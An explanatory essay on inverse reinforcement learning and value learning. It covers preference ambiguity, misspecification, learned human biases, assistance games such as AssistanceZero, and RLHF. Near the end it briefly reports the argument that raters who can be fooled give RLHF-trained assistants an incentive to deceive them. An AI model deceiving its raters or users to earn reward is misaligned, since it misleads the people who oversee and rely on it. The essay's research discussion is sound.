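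Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example with office supplies to show why the human should teach. Suppose a person values a staple at 0.51 points and a paperclip at 0.49. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person ignores the robot, they make two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot infers that the person prefers staples, but can't tell that the preference is slight, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, at a loss of 0.02 points, the robot infers that the two matter equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

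Expert demonstrations are therefore not always the best way to teach a robot, even one whose learning algorithm assumes them. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 different rewards, robots that used maximum-entropy IRL also did better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. However, the teachers were programs. Finding the best pair of strategies also assumes that the human and robot can coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

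### Ambitious and narrow value learning

*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, a 2015 essay by Paul Christiano on Arbital, describes two extremes of what a machine might try to learn. A narrow learner learns the goals a person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without creating new ones. An ambitious learner learns what people want in the very long run, well enough that if humanity disappeared, the machine could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted.

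In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah explains that the ambitious version is appealing because a system that knew what people care about could pursue it better than they can, while IRL for imitation can at best match human performance. But such a system would have to know people's preferences in situations nobody has faced, and Christiano doubts that there is always a single answer to what a person wants there.

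The Arbital essay defends the narrow version. A machine could learn that people want to stay in control of their AI systems and to understand their own goals better, and it could help with both without settling hard questions about the far future. But the essay concedes that a very capable machine could make much better long-term plans than any human, and that narrow learning may not be enough to use that ability well.

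Most reward learning in practical use is narrow in this sense. People who compare two summaries of a Reddit post show what they want from a summary, and a taxi driver's logs show what the driver wants from a route.

Some readers took IRL to be a nearly finished plan for the ambitious version. Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell had founded at Berkeley, rejected this in an online discussion. Shah wrote that researchers there did not think they just needed to run IRL to get the one true utility function (a score for every possible course of events), and that "we aren't even investigating that plan". Shah had put together a series of essays, *Value Learning*, partly to make this clear. When someone quoted Russell's description of the program, Shah agreed that it sounded like such a plan, but thought that the machine's uncertainty about people's preferences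 made it different.

### One commute, three explanations

The main objection to ambitious value learning, as Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set it out in 2018, has six steps:

1. Observers see only behavior, which depends both on a person's reward and on how the person turns that reward into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong call the second part the planner. It includes biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs.
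2. People make systematic mistakes, so a planner that is optimal apart from random noise is the wrong model.
3. If the planner can be anything at all, every reward fits every behavior.
4. More observation doesn't help, even if it reveals what the person would do in every possible situation.
5. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either.
6. The machine therefore needs assumptions about which behavior counts as a mistake, and it can't learn these from behavior alone.

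The commuter who takes the ring road 73% of the time illustrates the third step:

| How the commuter chooses | Reward for the ring road | Reward for the High Street | What a machine with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the better route | −4 | −5 | Take the ring road |
| Usually takes the worse route | 4 | 5 | Take the High Street |
| Follows habit and ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | Take either |

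All three explanations predict the same logs, so another thousand mornings would leave their relative odds unchanged. A second environment can help with potential shaping, but not here, because someone who reliably does the opposite of what they want would do so there too. The possible harm is also large. If every reward remains possible, the machine's worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss that any behavior could cause under any reward, whatever the machine does.

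Paul Christiano had called the same task the "easy goal inference problem" because the machine is given unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behavior. He argued that the problem is still hard even with both.

### Why simplicity doesn't decide

Scientists often reject a strange explanation because it is more complicated than the alternatives. Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that preferring simpler explanations does not reliably rule out wrong ones.

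Any explanation that fits a person's behavior consists of a planner and a reward, and running the planner on the reward gives the person's policy. A program that produces the explanation therefore needs only a few more lines to produce the policy. A few lines can also turn the policy into a useless explanation, in which the person acts this way whatever the reward is. If the shortest program for the policy has a million characters, no explanation can be much shorter, and the useless one is barely longer. The explanation in which the person does the opposite of what they want is about as short as the correct one, since it only adds two minus signs.

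Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the correct explanation is probably longer than the useless ones, because it has to include which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they offered for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct explanation would have to specify how much of each offer was bias. People also disagree about what is irrational, across cultures and within them.

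The first argument is a proof, except that it depends on the choice of programming language, since the correct explanation could be a single character in a contrived language. The second argument is a conjecture, but the objection holds without it, because the proof shows that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

The proof doesn't show that the missing assumptions have to be strong. Almost anyone would accept that people don't reliably do the opposite of what they want, and that assumption is enough to reject the second row of the table. Mindermann and Armstrong see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions. Stating assumptions that separate a mistake from a preference is harder in ordinary cases, such as a commuter who takes the High Street every day out of habit.

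### Ordinary mistakes

Steinhardt and Evans collected such cases in 2017:

| What the person does | What a simple model infers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to a café that has already closed | The person wanted a walk | The person didn't know it was closed |
| Keeps resetting a password | The person wants to reset it | People forget passwords |
| Leaves a paper until the last of nine days | The person doesn't care about the paper | People procrastinate |
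| Does 99 days of dull work for a goal on day 100 | The person enjoys dull work | The work is part of a long-term plan |

They ran IRL on the third case, with a simulated writer named Alice. One model assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After six days without work, it assigned a very high probability to her caring less about the paper than about avoiding the effort. When she finished on the last day, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the model now treated the whole sequence as noise. A model that allowed for people giving too much weight to immediate effort never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

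The fourth case shows why accurate prediction is a poor guide to values. A model that assumes the person enjoys dull work predicts 99 days out of 100 correctly. A model that includes the person's goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors elsewhere would bring its score below 99, and training for accuracy would then favor the wrong explanation.

### How small an error is harmless?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that IRL's standard models of behavior are wrong in most applications. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong these models can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. For the three most common models, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one.

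Potential shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and returns a reward that includes shaping with a potential Φ of 1,000 in one state and 0 elsewhere. Entering that state adds 900 points. Leaving it at the next step subtracts 1,000 points, or 900 after discounting, so the two cancel. If the person's discount factor is 0.89, the subtraction is only 890 after discounting, and every visit adds a spurious 10 points. The error grows in proportion to Φ, so it can be arbitrarily large.

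Small errors in the observed behavior can also reverse the inferred preference. A commuter who takes the ring road on 51% of mornings slightly prefers it, but a record that shows 49% implies the opposite. Little is at stake in this example, but Skalse and Abate's measure of error does not account for the overall size of a reward, so a reversed preference counts just as heavily when the person hardly cares.

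The analysis assumes that the algorithm can fit a person's behavior exactly, and under that assumption a wrong guess about how random the person's choices are does no harm.

These results concern guarantees, so they describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards an algorithm may learn, for example to those based on a short list of features, could avoid some of the problems, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. It is reasonable to hope that such a restriction would still allow for what someone wants when choosing a route, but much less reasonable to hope that it would allow for everything a person values.

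An engineer who only wants a machine to imitate an expert can often ignore these errors, since any reward that leads to good behavior is enough. This helps explain why IRL could work in robotics even though its model of people was poor.

### Learning how people err

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine could learn from data how a demonstrator plans. They simulated twelve demonstrators on small grids. Some looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping, and six of the twelve also chose partly at random. The researchers trained a neural network to plan the way the demonstrator did, then worked backwards through it to infer the reward.

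The table shows how much of the highest possible reward a perfect planner earned when it used the inferred reward. Each of the first two columns is an average over six demonstrators.

| Method | Demonstrators without random choices | Demonstrators with random choices | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume a noisily rational one | 75% | 85% | 80% |
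| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learn the planner from scratch | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning instead of a neural network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The version that learned the planner from scratch produced an almost useless reward, but it was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do when the walls of the grid moved. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. This is close to a practical example of Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, because the network modeled behavior well but got the values wrong.

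The same experiment also provides the best response to the theorem. Starting from an optimal planner amounts to assuming people are roughly competent, and this modest assumption raised the score from 3% to 86%.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from planning with an imprecise neural network. That holds for the demonstrators who made no random choices, even the biased ones. With demonstrators who did make random choices, exact planning did far worse than learning, perhaps because it allowed for too little randomness, so the conclusion depends on what kind of mistakes people make. All the demonstrators were programs, and each had the same bias in every task, while people's biases are unlikely to be so consistent.

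### More evidence and lasting doubt

Another reply is to use more kinds of evidence, such as comparisons as well as demonstrations. When the two conflict, the machine still needs an assumption about which behavior is mistaken. A commenter on Shah's essay on ambitious value learning suggested relying on what people say about how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this was better than most such assumptions but said it could also be wrong. For instance, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but they might be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about.

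Biases can even be useful evidence. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the person's path. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward. The observer learns more from the optimist, but only if the observer knows about the optimism.

Cooperative IRL instead lets the machine remain uncertain and ask before it does anything drastic. This makes ambiguity less dangerous, but the machine can only be uncertain about possibilities its designers included. The model that misread Alice started out uncertain but was very confident after six days. When two explanations fit all possible evidence equally well, their relative odds stay where the designers set them. Uncertainty helps most when the machine can resolve it by asking a question the person can answer.

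### Building a house without seeing the plan

Researchers now usually call cooperative IRL an assistance game. For years they could solve only tiny ones. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) exponentially reduced the computation required and removed the need to assume a rational human. But even in later work, researchers considered fewer than 20 possible goals.

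*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Both gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose one when either makes a mistake.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. One network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search through possible moves, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to train the assistant's choices.

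Training also required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared several models with them. Models trained to build as well as possible predicted people's actions badly, even though the task was only stacking blocks. After three minutes they had finished about 80% of a house, while the people had finished 25%. Models cloned from the recordings predicted actions well but had built only about 9% by then, probably because their errors compounded. A model that combined cloning with planning had built 26% and predicted people's actions almost as well as cloning alone.

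With this simulated person, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by imitation, similar to the first stage of RLHF, saved the person only four actions. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would remove the others.

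This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while still working out a goal, but weaker evidence that assistance games are better than RLHF. The researchers didn't test full RLHF, and besides simulated building data, the imitation assistant had recordings of a human assistant from only about nine sessions. The goal was also narrow, because each person had a fixed plan in view and what they wanted was already settled.

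Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a person with a task, and another would use a written description of the task to judge whether the assistant had completed it. This could reward an assistant for asking questions, and it would reduce the reward for fooling the user, because the judge would have the description of the real task. It would also shift much of the problem to whoever writes the descriptions and chooses the judge.

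### What the engineering record adds

The computation needed for planning and the work of designing reward features are poor reasons to give up on value learning. Newer methods have already reduced both, and AssistanceZero handles more goals than any method could a few years earlier. Practitioners with a deadline had good reason to avoid this computation and work, but the amount required could continue to fall.

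More computing power doesn't resolve ambiguity or misspecification, because it doesn't supply the missing assumptions. Both problems also affect learning from comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people usually choose the option they value more. If raters consistently mistake confident errors for correct answers, the fitted model assigns those errors high value. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that in RLHF, raters who can be fooled give an assistant an incentive to deceive them.

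Comparing two finished results avoids planning mistakes, such as going to a closed café, because the person doesn't have to plan anything. Comparisons help when people can recognize a good result, as with a folded shirt, and much less when they can't, as with a long legal argument or a policy whose effects take years to appear.

The successes of IRL don't show that it recovered anyone's values either. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covered only performance, and the bonus for the gated road in Nottingham made up for an error in the map. In most of the experiments, the researchers knew the goal in advance or could recognize success, so they could score the results. But people proposed value learning for situations in which nobody can write down the goal, and the experiments rarely tested those.

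### Did value learning fail or continue in another form?

This history can be read as evidence that value learning failed. In 2025, nine years after the cooperative IRL paper, Laidlaw and colleagues wrote that assistance games were still poorly studied and that researchers had largely dismissed them for complex problems. They called pretraining, fine-tuning and RLHF the dominant way to train assistants.

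The other reading is that value learning continued in a different form. RLHF, like IRL, infers a reward from human choices. Some researchers also want to bring back more of IRL. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) object that current methods tie what a system learns about safety to one policy, so developers can't easily inspect it, correct it or reuse it in the next model. They propose learning a separate reward model from expert data, without training a policy at the same time. People and automated testers would then search the reward model for faults and repair them, and developers could use it with many systems.

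This would revive the hope that people could inspect a reward before relying on it. So far it is a proposal illustrated in a toy world, and Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that the kinds of model that generalize best are the hardest to edit. Their reward measures how closely a situation resembles the expert data, so it doesn't separate what experts want from their mistakes. This avoids modeling human error but gives up IRL's original aim of explaining why the expert acts.

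The second reading fits narrow value learning well, since companies now routinely train language models on people's judgments. "Failed" is too strong for ambitious value learning, because nobody has tried it on a scale that could have succeeded. But the move to comparisons hasn't answered the theoretical objection. Anyone who attempts ambitious value learning will have to say which human behavior counts as a mistake, and defend that choice on grounds other than how well it predicts what people do.
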